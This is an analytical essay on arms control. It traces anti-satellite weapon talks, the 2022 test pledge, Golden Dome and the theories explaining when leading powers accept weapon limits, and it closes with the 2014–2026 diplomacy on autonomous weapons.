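The space shuttle was another obstacle. It could approach a satellite and bring it back in its cargo bay, and the Soviet Union insisted that any agreement cover it. The State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1977–1980, Volume XXVI* lists this demand and the difficulty of defining an anti-satellite capability as the main problems in the talks.

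The Soviet lead in developing these weapons probably mattered at least as much. Washington considered the Soviet interceptor operational, while the American replacement weapon, a small missile launched from an F-15 fighter, had not yet flown against a target. The Americans proposed a one-year ban on tests. *ASAT Arms Control* observes that a short ban would have stopped Soviet tests in space while American engineers kept working on the ground, whereas a permanent ban might have kept the United States behind. As in the MIRV talks of 1970, the American offer would have restricted the Soviet Union more than the United States.

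The third round ended in June 1979 without an agreement. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December, the talks never resumed.

### Congress and the F-15 missile

In August 1981, four months after the American space shuttle first flew, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty at the United Nations to ban weapons of any kind in orbit. In *Gromyko Proposes Treaty on Space Weapon*, a memo to Reagan's national security adviser, Stearman (1981) agreed with State Department analysts that the shuttle had probably prompted the offer, and said that Moscow usually sought agreements when it saw the United States pulling ahead. The draft treaty would have banned American defences in orbit but not weapons launched from the ground or air.

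A second Soviet draft in August 1983 went further and would have required both sides to destroy their existing anti-satellite weapons. It also banned military use of crewed spacecraft, which the United States was unlikely to accept because the shuttle carried its spy satellites. That month the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, promised not to be the first to put anti-satellite weapons in space. The Reagan administration refused to negotiate on either draft. Its March 1984 report to Congress cited the difficulty of verification and Soviet satellites that could direct attacks on American forces. So Reagan wanted the weapon to destroy those satellites in a war.

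For the 1985 budget year, Congress allowed no more than three tests against objects in space, and only after the president certified that he was trying in good faith to negotiate limits on anti-satellite weapons. Reagan sent the certification on 20 August 1985 (White House, 1985). On 13 September, Major Doug Pearson fired a missile from an F-15 and destroyed P78-1, an American research satellite. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Flying Tomato Can*, naval scientists were still using the satellite and were surprised when it stopped sending data.

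In December Congress banned tests of the missile against objects in space until 30 September 1986 (Los Angeles Times' *Plan to Continue ASAT Testing Reported*), and it later renewed the ban. The Soviet Union had declared its own moratorium, and Peace Magazine called the two decisions together the first significant mutual constraint on the arms race since SALT II. The ban still allowed tests without a target in space, and the Air Force planned to aim the missile at the heat of a star. In September 1986 Reagan's missile-defence programme steered two of its own spacecraft into each other in low orbit. The ban did not cover this test because it applied only to the F-15 weapon.

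Reagan (1987) complained to Congress of a "unilateral Soviet advantage", because the Soviet Union had a working interceptor and the United States did not. The Pentagon cancelled its missile in 1988 after the test ban, cost overruns and technical trouble. That spring the House of Representatives rejected a permanent test ban by 205 votes to 197 (Los Angeles Times' *House Rejects Banning ASAT Tests in Space*), but the administration had already given up its test plans.

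In this case, domestic pressure made the American government accept a limit that the president and the Air Force opposed. The restraint outlasted that pressure, and the United States did not destroy another satellite until 2008. The collapse of the Soviet Union made this easier by removing the main target.

### Interceptions in 2007, 2008 and 2021

China ended the long pause on 11 January 2007, when it hit one of its old weather satellites with a ground-launched missile. The government said nothing for twelve days. The Space Force fact sheet says the missile became an operational weapon against satellites in low orbit.

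On 20 February 2008 an American warship destroyed a failed spy satellite that was about to fall to earth, using an SM-3 missile-defence interceptor with modified software. Officials said the satellite's tank of toxic fuel might endanger people on the ground. The danger was real but small, and many observers suspected that the shot was a response to China. It showed that the United States could turn a missile defence into an anti-satellite weapon at short notice. Brett (2026), in *US Direct Ascent Anti-satellite Testing Fact Sheet*, concludes that the country keeps this ability, although it does not acknowledge having a dedicated anti-satellite weapon.

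Russia hit an old Soviet satellite on 15 November 2021, probably with its Nudol interceptor. US Space Command expected the debris to stay in orbit for years and perhaps decades (U.S. European Command's *Russian Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Test Creates Significant, Long-Lasting Space Debris*). Russia's foreign ministry said the debris threatened nobody.

### The Chinese-Russian draft treaty

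Eight days before the American interception of 2008, China and Russia presented a draft treaty to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which works by consensus. Parties to the treaty would promise not to place weapons in orbit and not to use or threaten force against space objects. The two governments submitted a revised version in June 2014.

American officials objected that the draft did not ban building, testing or storing ground-based weapons that could hit satellites, such as the missile China had fired the year before. They also objected that a country could build orbital weapons, store them on earth and launch them quickly after leaving the treaty.

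The draft's definition of a weapon was also a problem. It covered devices that a state had made or converted to destroy, damage or disrupt other objects, so it depended on intent, which is hard to judge from outside. A satellite that can refuel another can also push it out of orbit. In July 2020 a Russian satellite released a fast-moving object. The United States accused Russia of testing a weapon, and Russia said it was only inspecting its own equipment.

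Both versions left verification to a possible later protocol, and the United States argued that no available method could verify a ban on weapons in orbit. That argument is strong for weapons in orbit, because nobody can inspect a satellite closely without approaching it in a way that worries its owner. But it does not explain why the United States never offered a treaty against destructive tests, which anyone with good radar can detect. In any case, Bush's 2006 space policy opposed any new legal regime that would limit American access to space or its use.

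The argument that China and Russia were followers trying to bind the leader rests on the timing of their draft and on the weapons it would have allowed. They circulated their first outline in June 2002, the month the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and the draft would have restored the treaty's ban on missile defences in orbit. The United States had done far more work on such defences than anyone else. The draft allowed ground-launched missiles, which were the cheapest way for China and Russia to threaten American satellites. Gromyko's 1981 draft also allowed them.

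But a proposal can be sincere even if it benefits the countries making it. China then had a small nuclear arsenal, and it had reason to fear that American interceptors in orbit could stop the few missiles that survived a first strike. It would probably have kept a promise not to build such interceptors, because it had no plans to. The United States has made one-sided offers too. Perkovich writes that recent administrations have often urged China to negotiate on terms they knew it would reject, partly to win money for weapons at home. The draft looks most like an attempt by followers to freeze the leader's progress in the field where they feared it most, while giving up little themselves.

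### The pledge of April 2022

On 18 April 2022 Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would no longer conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles. The policy had been implicit since 2008, according to a statement by the Secure World Foundation, a research group (SatNews, *Secure World Foundation Applauds U.S. Government Policy Regarding ASAT Testing*, 2022).

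Canada, New Zealand, Japan, Germany, Britain, South Korea, Switzerland, Australia and France made the same promise by the end of the year. By late 2023, 37 states had made it, including Norway, Costa Rica and all 27 members of the European Union. Of these, only the United States had ever destroyed a satellite with a missile. China, Russia and India, the other three countries that had done so, did not join.

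In December 2022 the United Nations General Assembly adopted an American-led resolution calling on all states to make the commitment. It passed by 155 votes to 9, with 9 abstentions. China, Russia, Belarus, Bolivia, the Central African Republic, Cuba, Iran, Nicaragua and Syria voted against it, and India abstained. Opponents of such a ban say it covers too little, because it leaves states free to develop, deploy and use the weapons and does not cover weapons in space. American officials had criticised the Chinese-Russian draft in much the same way, and each side's proposal left out the systems it most wanted to keep.

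The United States gave up very little by pledging not to conduct destructive anti-satellite missile tests. It had already hit satellites in 1985 and 2008, and the pledge still lets it keep and improve its interceptors, test them against missiles, and fire them past satellites without hitting them. The Federation of American Scientists argues that a destructive test has little military value for anyone, since the debris threatens the tester's own satellites and rivals already know what its interceptors can do. It also argues that the United States would almost certainly not have made the pledge if it had doubted its ability to disrupt enemy satellites in wartime.

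The United States potentially stood to gain much more from the pledge than it gave up. American companies and armed forces operate most of the world's active satellites, so the country would benefit more than any other if nobody conducted such tests. The pledge needed no Senate vote because it was unilateral, and no inspectors because a violation would leave a cloud of fragments that other countries could track. It was a sensible step, but it is weak evidence about whether a leading power will give up something it still needs.

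### Russia's veto on nuclear weapons in orbit

In February 2024 the White House confirmed that Russia was developing an anti-satellite weapon that would violate the Outer Space Treaty, whose Article IV bans nuclear weapons in orbit. American officials said the weapon would carry a nuclear device and linked it to Cosmos 2553, a satellite Russia had launched in February 2022 into an unusually high orbit with strong natural radiation. Russia said the satellite was testing equipment, and President Vladimir Putin denied any plan to put nuclear weapons in space.

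A nuclear explosion in low orbit could disable satellites over a huge area, as the 1962 test had shown on a small scale. It would affect Russian satellites as well as others, but Russia has far fewer to lose. The weapon could therefore appeal to a follower that cannot match American satellites one by one.

On 24 April 2024 the United States and Japan asked the Security Council to reaffirm the ban and to call on states not to develop nuclear weapons for use in orbit. Thirteen members voted in favour, China abstained and Russia vetoed the text. Russia and China had tried to amend it to cover all weapons in space. Russia's own draft with a similar aim failed in May, with seven votes for, seven against and one abstention.

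Russia's veto did not change its obligations, since it remains a party to the Outer Space Treaty. But Russia refused to repeat its promise not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, which Moscow had found easy to make in 1967, when such weapons had little use against targets on the ground. They would be much more useful today against the thousands of satellites in low orbit.

### Golden Dome

The United States now plans the space-based defences that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty prohibited. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a shield against all kinds of missile attack, later called Golden Dome, that would include interceptors in orbit. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) describes these as satellites that would ram ballistic missiles whose engines are still burning. The Outer Space Treaty does not forbid these interceptors.

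The engines of a long-range missile burn for only three to five minutes. Suppose an interceptor can travel 600 kilometres in the time available. It could then reach targets within a circle of about 1.1 million square kilometres, out of the earth's 510 million, so roughly 450 interceptors must be in orbit to keep an average of one within reach of a given launch site. Defending against ten missiles fired together would take about 4,500. Better-chosen orbits could reduce this number, while slow decisions and misses would increase it. Scoles (2026), in *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*, also reports that the Golden Dome plan might need thousands, and none exist yet.

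These numbers are part of the reason the programme's first aims are modest. General Michael Guetlein, who runs it, said in September 2026 that the first stage, due by 2028, would combine existing systems to defend against attacks by "rogue" states and surprise strikes on national leaders. The second stage, due by 2035, would add new technologies, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). In August Guetlein announced that twelve contractors had passed ground tests in a prize contest for the orbital interceptors. Each team that completes the contest's next stage, which begins flight tests in 2027, will receive $126 million, and the first to succeed will get another $40 million.

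Guetlein puts the cost at $185 billion over ten years. The Congressional Budget Office estimates $1.2 trillion over twenty years for a system that does everything Trump ordered. The Pentagon has refused the office's requests for briefings. The two estimates are probably for different systems, and Guetlein's is plausible only for one much smaller than Trump promised.

Congress gave the programme nearly $25 billion in 2025, and its deputy director says all of its funding is committed to contracts (DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026)). The administration asked for another $17.1 billion through a special budget bill that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. In November 2026 the Republican-led Senate appropriations committee proposed adding $9.4 billion through the ordinary budget instead and requiring an independent cost estimate. The committee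 thought relying on special bills threatened the programme (Lawrence's *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* (2026)). Later that month the White House asked Congress to allow $5 billion more under stopgap funding (Aviation Week's *Golden Dome, Munitions Funding Protections Needed* (2026)). As in 1985, the strongest limit on an American space weapon comes from Congress, though this time senators support the weapon and are arguing about how to pay for it.

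China and Russia condemned the plan in a joint statement in May 2025. Even a small constellation would matter to them, because Secure World Foundation (2025) judges that the interceptors would also work as co-orbital weapons against satellites. The 2022 pledge would not restrict tests of the interceptors, since it covers only missiles launched from Earth. The Federation of American Scientists suggests extending it to every test that creates debris. Washington might be able to accept that without giving up much by testing the interceptors only against missiles that are still climbing, because most of the fragments would soon fall back to Earth.

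## Which explanations fit the weapons cases

No single explanation fits every case from 1899 to 2026. In the table, perceived value is how valuable the leader's officials thought the weapon was at the time. A limit needs inspection if rivals could not check compliance from outside, by satellite, radar or espionage.

| Case | Leader and lead | Response | Perceived value | Rival catching up? | Inspection needed? | Durability |
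|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expanding bullets, 1899 | Britain; few others had them | Refused, joined 1907 | High in colonies, uncertain in Europe | No | No | In force |
| Gas shells, 1899 | Nobody yet; Germany by 1915 | Accepted, then defected | Low, then high | Yes, within months | No | 16 years |
| Bombing from the air, 1907 | France; narrow | Refused | High | Yes | No | Never bound the main air powers |
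| Battleships, 1922 | Britain; shrinking | Accepted parity with the United States | High | Yes | No | To the mid-1930s |
| Use of gas, 1925 | Disputed; United States had a large plant | Proposed, ratified 1975 | Moderate | Others had gas | No | Held mainly where victims could retaliate |
| Atomic weapons, 1946 | United States; monopoly for four years | Offered terms the follower refused | Very high | Yes | Yes | No agreement |
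| Nuclear tests above ground, 1963 | United States; ahead in underground tests | Proposed and joined | Low | Yes | No | In force |
| Nuclear weapons in orbit, 1967 | No clear leader | Both powers joined | Low | No | No | In force, in doubt since 2024 |
| MIRVs, 1970 | United States; five years | Offered terms the follower refused | High | Yes | Disputed | No ban took effect |
| Biological weapons, 1969–72 | United States; mature programme | Gave up its stock, then joined | Low | Yes, in secret | Yes, none agreed | Soviet Union cheated for 20 years |
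| Missile defence, 1972 | Disputed | Joined, left 2002 | Disputed, later high | Unclear | No | 30 years |
| Anti-satellite weapons, 1978–79 | Soviet Union; working interceptor | Talks failed | High | Yes | Yes | No agreement |
| Chemical weapons, 1991–97 | Shared with the Soviet Union | Joined with exemptions | Low by 1991 | Weaker states were | Yes, and agreed | In force; Russia and Syria broke it |
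| Blinding lasers, 1995 | United States; China close | Shaped, joined 2009 | Low | Yes | No | No proven breach |
| Landmines, 1997 | United States; self-destructing mines | Stayed out, mostly complied | Moderate | Rivals had mines | For stocks, none agreed | Five members left |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | United States; no clear lead over Russia | Stayed out, mostly complied to 2023 | High in large wars | Rivals had them | For stocks, none agreed | One member left |
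| Destructive satellite tests, 2022 | United States; most satellites | Pledged first | Low | Rivals had tested | No | Kept, but rivals have not joined |

### Low military value

Low military value explains more of these outcomes than any other factor. Leading powers did not join limits on early air power, atomic bombs, MIRVs, anti-satellite weapons or cluster munitions, all of which their officials valued highly. Battleships are the exception, because they were also highly valued but leading powers accepted the 1922 treaty, which capped their numbers without banning them.

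This explanation can become circular, because it is easy to call a weapon useless once a government has given it up. But some of the evidence predates the decision, since American officials had already dismissed bombs in orbit and biological weapons when they gave them up.

A weapon's low value is worse at explaining timing, as the 1995 laser decision shows. Governments also disagree about value. Soviet leaders expanded their biological weapons programme in the same years that Washington judged such weapons nearly worthless.

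A state can support banning a weapon because it expects the weapon to be valuable, if it fears the weapon more than it wants it. In 1899 Lord Wolseley, a senior British general, urged the army to explore dropping bombs from balloons, because better weapons could make up for small numbers. Britain refused the balloon ban that year, but supported its renewal in 1907 because it was concerned for its navy. It did not take either position because it thought bombing was useless. China and Russia have opposed American interceptors in orbit out of a similar concern. A leader therefore has to weigh what it gains by having the weapon against what it loses if its rivals have it too.

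Banning a weapon before anyone has used it has a mixed record. Such bans worked for blinding lasers and for bombs in orbit, but the ban on gas shells failed within sixteen years, and nobody proposed a MIRV ban in time. Campaigners for an early ban also have no victims of the new weapon to point to, so they compare it to older weapons. A 1994 Red Cross pamphlet, for example, linked lasers to the soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War.

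Early limits that fail can still be useful later. No government adopted the 1923 rules on bombing, yet the League of Nations drew on them when it condemned air raids in Spain and China in the 1930s. In 1963 a Tokyo court treated them as customary law when it judged the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. This influence was slow to develop and did not help the people in those cities.

### Freezing a lead

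The wish to freeze a lead explains the limits that leaders proposed better than the limits that countries signed. The Baruch Plan, the American MIRV proposal of 1970 and the one-year test ban proposed in the anti-satellite talks would all have restricted the Soviet Union more than the United States, and the Soviet Union accepted none of them. The limits it signed in 1963 and 1972 covered areas where it had already caught up or had larger numbers. A country that is behind has little reason to accept staying behind permanently unless it gets something in return or is forced to.

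The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is the main success of this kind, and it involved two leading powers acting together. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) note in *Dual Use Deception* that some scholars hold that Washington and Moscow colluded to write the treaty and coerced other states into joining, while others find that states without nuclear weapons won concessions in exchange for signing.

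Some American critics think the United States has lost out through arms control. The foreword to Dodge's *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (2026) describes a century of agreements whose results were "predictably disadvantageous for the United States". Soviet cheating on biological weapons is the best evidence for this view. The MIRV case is evidence against it, because the lack of a limit hurt the United States. Maurer argues instead that Washington used arms control to keep its advantages. Both views are too general, because American officials often misjudged which side a limit would favour.

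### Fear of spread

Fear that a weapon would spread is a good explanation for the American decisions to accept limits on chemical weapons in 1991 and blinding lasers in 1995, and it probably contributed to the decision on biological weapons. But the same fear has often led to more weapons. Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb after the Soviet atomic test in 1949, and reports of Soviet lasers helped start the American laser programmes.

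These cases seem to differ in whether the leader had a substitute for the weapon being limited. The United States could give up biological and chemical weapons because it had nuclear weapons and the strongest conventional forces, and a rival that acquired these cheap weapons could only narrow the American lead. The United States had no such substitute for the hydrogen bomb. This is an inference from a few cases, and officials seldom explained their decisions this way. Meselson's argument about the low cost of biological weapons came closest.

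### Inspection that reveals too much

Coe and Vaynman ask why rivals don't agree to the balance of power that an arms race would produce and save the money. Their explanation is the danger that inspectors will learn too much. Fear of cheating is not a full explanation, because a state can prove that it is complying by letting inspectors in.

In their model, one state might arm in secret while another watches it. Leaving out a small discount for delay, the watched state will comply if:

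[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, τ is the chance that the other side detects a programme that has not yet succeeded, and k is the programme's cost. S is what the two states together save by avoiding a race or a war, which is the largest reward a deal can offer. G is what the cheater gains from having the new weapon, compared with getting caught.

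Suppose λ is 10%, k is 1 and S is 10. If G is 50, the right side is 4 and the left side is 1 + 9τ, so a one-in-three chance of detection is enough. Spies and satellites might provide that. If G is 100, the right side is 9, and the chance of detection must be about 89%. The watched state would then probably have to admit inspectors. But inspectors that thorough may also learn where its forces are weak, and the other side may decide to attack rather than keep the deal. If so, the watched state will refuse them, and no agreement is possible.

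Without that side effect, a deal would always be possible in the model, however tempting it was to cheat, because monitoring could in principle be perfect. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that the main results still hold when both states can arm.

Their best evidence comes from the years between the world wars, when the same governments limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build in open yards, so spies could count them. Civilian aircraft factories could switch to making bombers. France would not accept limits on land or air forces without inspection, but Britain refused inspection because its stocks of war material had fallen to what the Admiralty called a "dangerously low level". If France learned this, it would doubt Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

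Iraq shows how much harm the problem can do. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The security office that hid those programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to contact people plotting to overthrow him. Officials in Washington took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003. But Iraq was a weak state under threat of attack, so the case is better evidence of how followers behave than of how leaders do.

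Governments can sometimes design inspections that reveal less. In the early 1980s American negotiators demanded "anytime, anywhere" access to Soviet missile sites, then decided they could not accept the same access at home. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, relied on narrower inspections. At one production plant, inspectors could use a sensor to check whether a departing missile was banned without seeing the design of the permitted ones.

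Coe and Vaynman's argument fits the agreements in the table, since most of the limits that leaders accepted either covered only use or could be checked by outsiders. It explains the MIRV case poorly. Radars could detect the tests, but the two powers still failed to ban them. The Biological Weapons Convention is a harder case, because Washington's willingness to do without inspectors implies a small G, while Soviet leaders evidently thought G was large.

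### Technologies with civilian twins

Vaynman and Volpe argue that inspection is harder when outsiders cannot easily tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, because inspectors must look more closely. It is also harder when the technology is built deeply into the armed forces and the economy, because each visit exposes more unrelated secrets. The worst case is a technology with both problems, which they call a "dead zone" for arms control.

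"Dual Use Deception" sorts 24 modern weapons technologies in 29 case studies, with more than one for technologies that changed over time. Cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and space technology since 1970 fall in what it calls the dead zone, where military and civilian versions look alike and the technology is widely used. States have agreed to almost no limits on these. Nuclear technology also looks alike in its civilian and military forms, but it sits apart from other industries, so inspectors can enter a reactor without learning much about the army. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear industrial secrets, but not that they would expose conventional forces. Warships, tanks and aircraft are widely used but easy to recognise, and states have agreed to limits on them that could be checked by spying or restricted visits.

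The history of long-range rockets is the sharpest test of the theory. A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964. Satellites had already found the main Soviet space facilities, but American analysts could not tell the space programme from the missile force, because both used the same boosters and launch sites. By 1971 missiles sat in silos and space rockets had become a different kind of machine, and the United States stopped asking for inspectors. Coe and Vaynman attribute the change to better satellites. But satellites improved in the same few years that missiles and space rockets became easier to tell apart, so we can't determine from this case which mattered more.

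Vaynman and Volpe's treatment of the dead zone makes their theory difficult to refute. They count the absence of an agreement as support, but they also count the Biological Weapons Convention as support because it had no verification. The Soviet Union's lead is another likely cause of the failure of the anti-satellite talks. Vaynman and Volpe do say that technology is only one of several influences, and the MIRV case supports this. Long-range missiles were easy to recognise and had few other uses by 1970, so under the theory a ban faced few technical obstacles, and the actual obstacles were political.

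They suggest limiting behaviour that other states can see when those states cannot check possession. The 2022 pledge on satellite tests does this, but other states learn of a violation only after the debris is in orbit.

### Moral and domestic pressure

Public and legislative pressure changed American conduct most clearly in 1985, when Congress stopped tests of the F-15 missile against the president's wishes. It also helps explain the timing of the laser decision. But domestic politics worked against limits in the 1920s, when the gas lobby defeated the Geneva Protocol, and again in 1997, when the Senate attached conditions that weakened chemical inspections. American policy on landmines changed while conduct stayed the same, so a change of government is a poor guide to what an army will do.

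According to New Books Network's summary of *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman argues that uncertainty from a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible. Mikhail Gorbachev's rise fits this argument. The Soviet leadership under him accepted inspectors after concluding that the military had resisted them largely to hide its own waste and incompetence. Most of the American decisions in the table came without comparable upheaval.

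### Criteria for success

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, combine many of these influences and add a test of feasibility to the weighing of usefulness against horror. A limit is feasible if the rule is clear, armies can obey it, states can check on each other, and few states need to agree. Gas shows that usefulness alone does not determine whether states accept a limit. Even the threat of gas forces soldiers to fight in masks, which slows them and makes their aim worse, yet most states have given it up.

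Clear and total bans have lasted better in war than rules about when a weapon is allowed. In August 1940 German crews bombed central London by mistake, Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and restraint on bombing cities collapsed. A country can't make that kind of mistake with a weapon it doesn't have. Lamberth and Scharre also cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between 1900 and 1991, in which violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other. American restraint on biological weapons is an exception, since it continued after Soviet cheating was discovered.

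A treaty that needs only a few states is easier to conclude, but not necessarily more durable. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the INF Treaty both ended after one of the two main parties withdrew, while the Chemical Weapons Convention has survived several violations. A larger problem is that Scharre and Lamberth drew their criteria from the same history that the criteria explain. They also don't weight the criteria, so when a weapon is both useful and horrifying, analysts tend to rely on the known outcome to decide which mattered more.

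### When the stronger side accepts a loss

In *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe*, Lippert (2025) asks when a stronger state will give up some of its advantage. The study, written with Jordan Becker, covers 29 European agreements made between 1919 and 2015, from the peace treaties after the First World War to the Minsk agreements on Ukraine. It examines whether the stronger side thought the wider world was stable, whether it thought the military balance was dangerous, and whether it was short of money.

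The stronger side accepted a relative loss in seven of the 29 agreements, and the ranking did not reverse in any of them. It accepted a relative loss in five of the nine cases where it was short of money and in two of the other twenty. All three conditions were present in four cases, and the stronger side accepted a relative loss in all four. In three of these it accepted parity: Britain in battleships in 1922, the Soviet Union in intermediate-range missiles in 1987, and the Warsaw Pact in tanks and other heavy weapons in 1990.

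These cases matter because the stronger side gave up weapons it valued. However, they concern the number of weapons more than their quality, and the Soviet Union still had its long-range nuclear missiles. The study's predictions are right in 23 of 29 cases, only one more than if it had predicted "no change" every time. The finding about money is more useful than the full model, but it relies on the authors' own judgment of whether each government was short of money.

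### What the cases cannot settle

Seventeen cases are few, and they are not independent. The landmine ban gave campaigners a model for the cluster munitions ban, and the same two governments negotiated most of the nuclear limits. The United States led, or had a claim to lead, in eleven of the seventeen, so its particular traits, such as the two-thirds vote in the Senate and a preference for quality over numbers, may be mistaken for traits of leaders in general. Britain in 1899 and France in 1907 behaved in similar ways, which slightly reduces this concern. Evidence from the Soviet and Chinese sides is much thinner because most of the archives remain closed.

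Governments also rarely spend years negotiating a limit that looks hopeless, so the proposals that left a record were probably the easier ones. This makes leading powers look more willing to accept limits than they are. Unspoken restraint biases the record the other way, because it leaves no treaty for historians to count.

Leaders may also accept only limits that require them to give up little. If so, even perfect compliance would not be evidence that a treaty had constrained the leader, because it would have behaved the same way without one. In three of the most encouraging cases, the United States had already chosen to give up the weapons in question, which were its biological weapons, its blinding laser and most of its chemical weapons. The treaties still mattered because they bound other countries, but these cases are poor evidence that a treaty can make a leader give up something it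 wants.

Closely matched cases avoid some of these problems. The 1969 review's different results for biological and chemical weapons are good evidence that military value matters, and the contrast between warships and aircraft after 1918 is good evidence that inspection does. The Senate's opposite treatment of two similar gas bans in 1922 and 1926 isolates the effect of domestic politics about as well as a historical comparison can. There is no such pair for a weapon that a leader considered decisive, because no leader in the table agreed to give one up.

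## Military AI and autonomous weapons, 2014 to 2026

Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) first met to discuss autonomous weapons in May 2014. In November 2026 they agreed to continue the talks until 2028. In the meantime, armies have started using AI to find targets and steer weapons, so governments are arguing about limits on a technology whose military value is rising.

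No country clearly leads in these weapons. American companies have the best general AI models, China makes most of the world's small drones, and Russia and Ukraine have the most experience of drone warfare. The United States and Russia have still both opposed binding rules.

### What counts as human control

An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Laura Bruun of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, uses this definition, and the United Nations has a similar one. Some old weapons fit it, including the Phalanx gun, which the US Navy has had since 1980. The Phalanx can track and shoot at incoming missiles without waiting for an order, because a sailor would be too slow. A drone does not fit if its pilot picks out a truck on a screen and then lets software follow it, because a person chose the target.

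Many cases are harder to classify. Suppose a commander sends twenty drones to destroy any armoured vehicle they find in a valley over the next two hours. She chooses the place, time and type of target, but nobody chooses the particular vehicles, and a drone might mistake a tractor for a tank.

The Red Cross and many governments want a treaty that requires "meaningful human control" over the use of force. The British campaign group Article 36 popularised the phrase in 2013, but governments have not agreed on what it means. If it means that a person must approve each attack, it would be illegal for a commander to order drones to hunt and attack targets on their own. If it means only that she must understand the drones and limit where and for how long they hunt, the order might be lawful.

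The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, says that weapons must let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a paper for the CCW talks, presents the directive as a way to ensure that weapons do what commanders intend. The directive requires senior officials to approve certain kinds of autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but it does not ban them. The word "appropriate" leaves the Pentagon to decide how much judgment a weapon needs, and a defense secretary can change the directive alone, as Pete Hegseth did with the landmine policy in 2025.

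### Existing law and voluntary standards

The members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) set up a group of governmental experts, which first met in November 2017. The United States wrote in its paper for that meeting, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), that the law of war "provides a robust and appropriate framework" for regulating all weapons. Most governments at the meeting already thought a binding treaty was the best option, according to a campaigner's daily report on the talks, *Do killer robots dream of eating sheep?* (Acheson, 2017).

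In 2019 the members agreed on a list of guiding principles, such as keeping humans responsible for decisions to use weapons. While governments were still discussing the list, Human Rights Watch (2019) complained that it did not even mention a binding treaty as a possible goal.

The Biden administration was more open to a treaty, at least in theory. In 2022 the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea proposed that governments first spell out how existing law restricts autonomous weapons. A State Department spokesperson told the news site Breaking Defense (2023) that the experts could then "responsibly develop" a formal treaty. The spokesperson said talks on a binding text before then were "likely to fail" because governments disagreed so much about what they were regulating.

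The United States put more effort into a voluntary standard. In February 2023, at a summit in The Hague, the State Department launched a Political Declaration on the responsible military use of AI. According to a later US submission to the United Nations, the declaration's ten measures apply to every military use of AI, not only to weapons. They include legal reviews, testing, training, and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. More than fifty states have endorsed the declaration, but China and Russia have not.

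The United States gave up very little by issuing the declaration, because the measures in it resemble the Pentagon's own rules. The November 2023 version omitted the first version's statement that humans should stay in control of decisions about using nuclear weapons.

Support for even voluntary rules has since weakened. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on responsible military AI in The Hague, where both the United States and China endorsed a joint call to action. In Seoul in 2024, the United States endorsed the final document and China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, neither country endorsed the final document, and only 35 of the 85 governments present did.

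### How the three powers voted

In October 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the Red Cross called for a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. The following month the General Assembly's disarmament committee passed its first resolution on the subject by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to the Future of Life Institute (2024), which campaigns for a treaty. The United States voted for it, Russia voted against, and China abstained.

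On 29 October 2026, the committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for another resolution, which called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". The totals had barely changed in three years, but the United States had changed sides. It voted against the resolution, along with Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

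The United States first voted no in 2025, after President Trump returned to office. The later resolutions asked for more than the first one, which may explain part of the change. American policy on a treaty changed less than its votes did, since no administration has supported starting talks on a binding text.

China has never voted against these resolutions, and it has said it could accept a ban on some autonomous weapons. But in a 2022 paper for the expert group, it defined the weapons it would ban as ones that nobody can stop after launch, that involve no human at any stage, and that kill indiscriminately. No competent army would want such a weapon, so China could join a treaty that used this definition without giving up anything it plans to build.

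### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November with three plans for further work on autonomous weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year (Løvold, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, 2026). Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the committee on autonomous weapons, proposed 30 days over two years, also leading to a draft protocol. The United States proposed five more years of expert meetings to produce a nonbinding document.

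*US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) quotes the American case for nonbinding rules from a paper of 4 November. The United States argued that governments could adopt and update such rules more quickly as the technology changed, and that the rules would avoid separate legal regimes for countries that had ratified a treaty and countries that had not. The second argument is weak, because separate regimes would arise only if some countries stayed out of the treaty, and the United States would be one of them.

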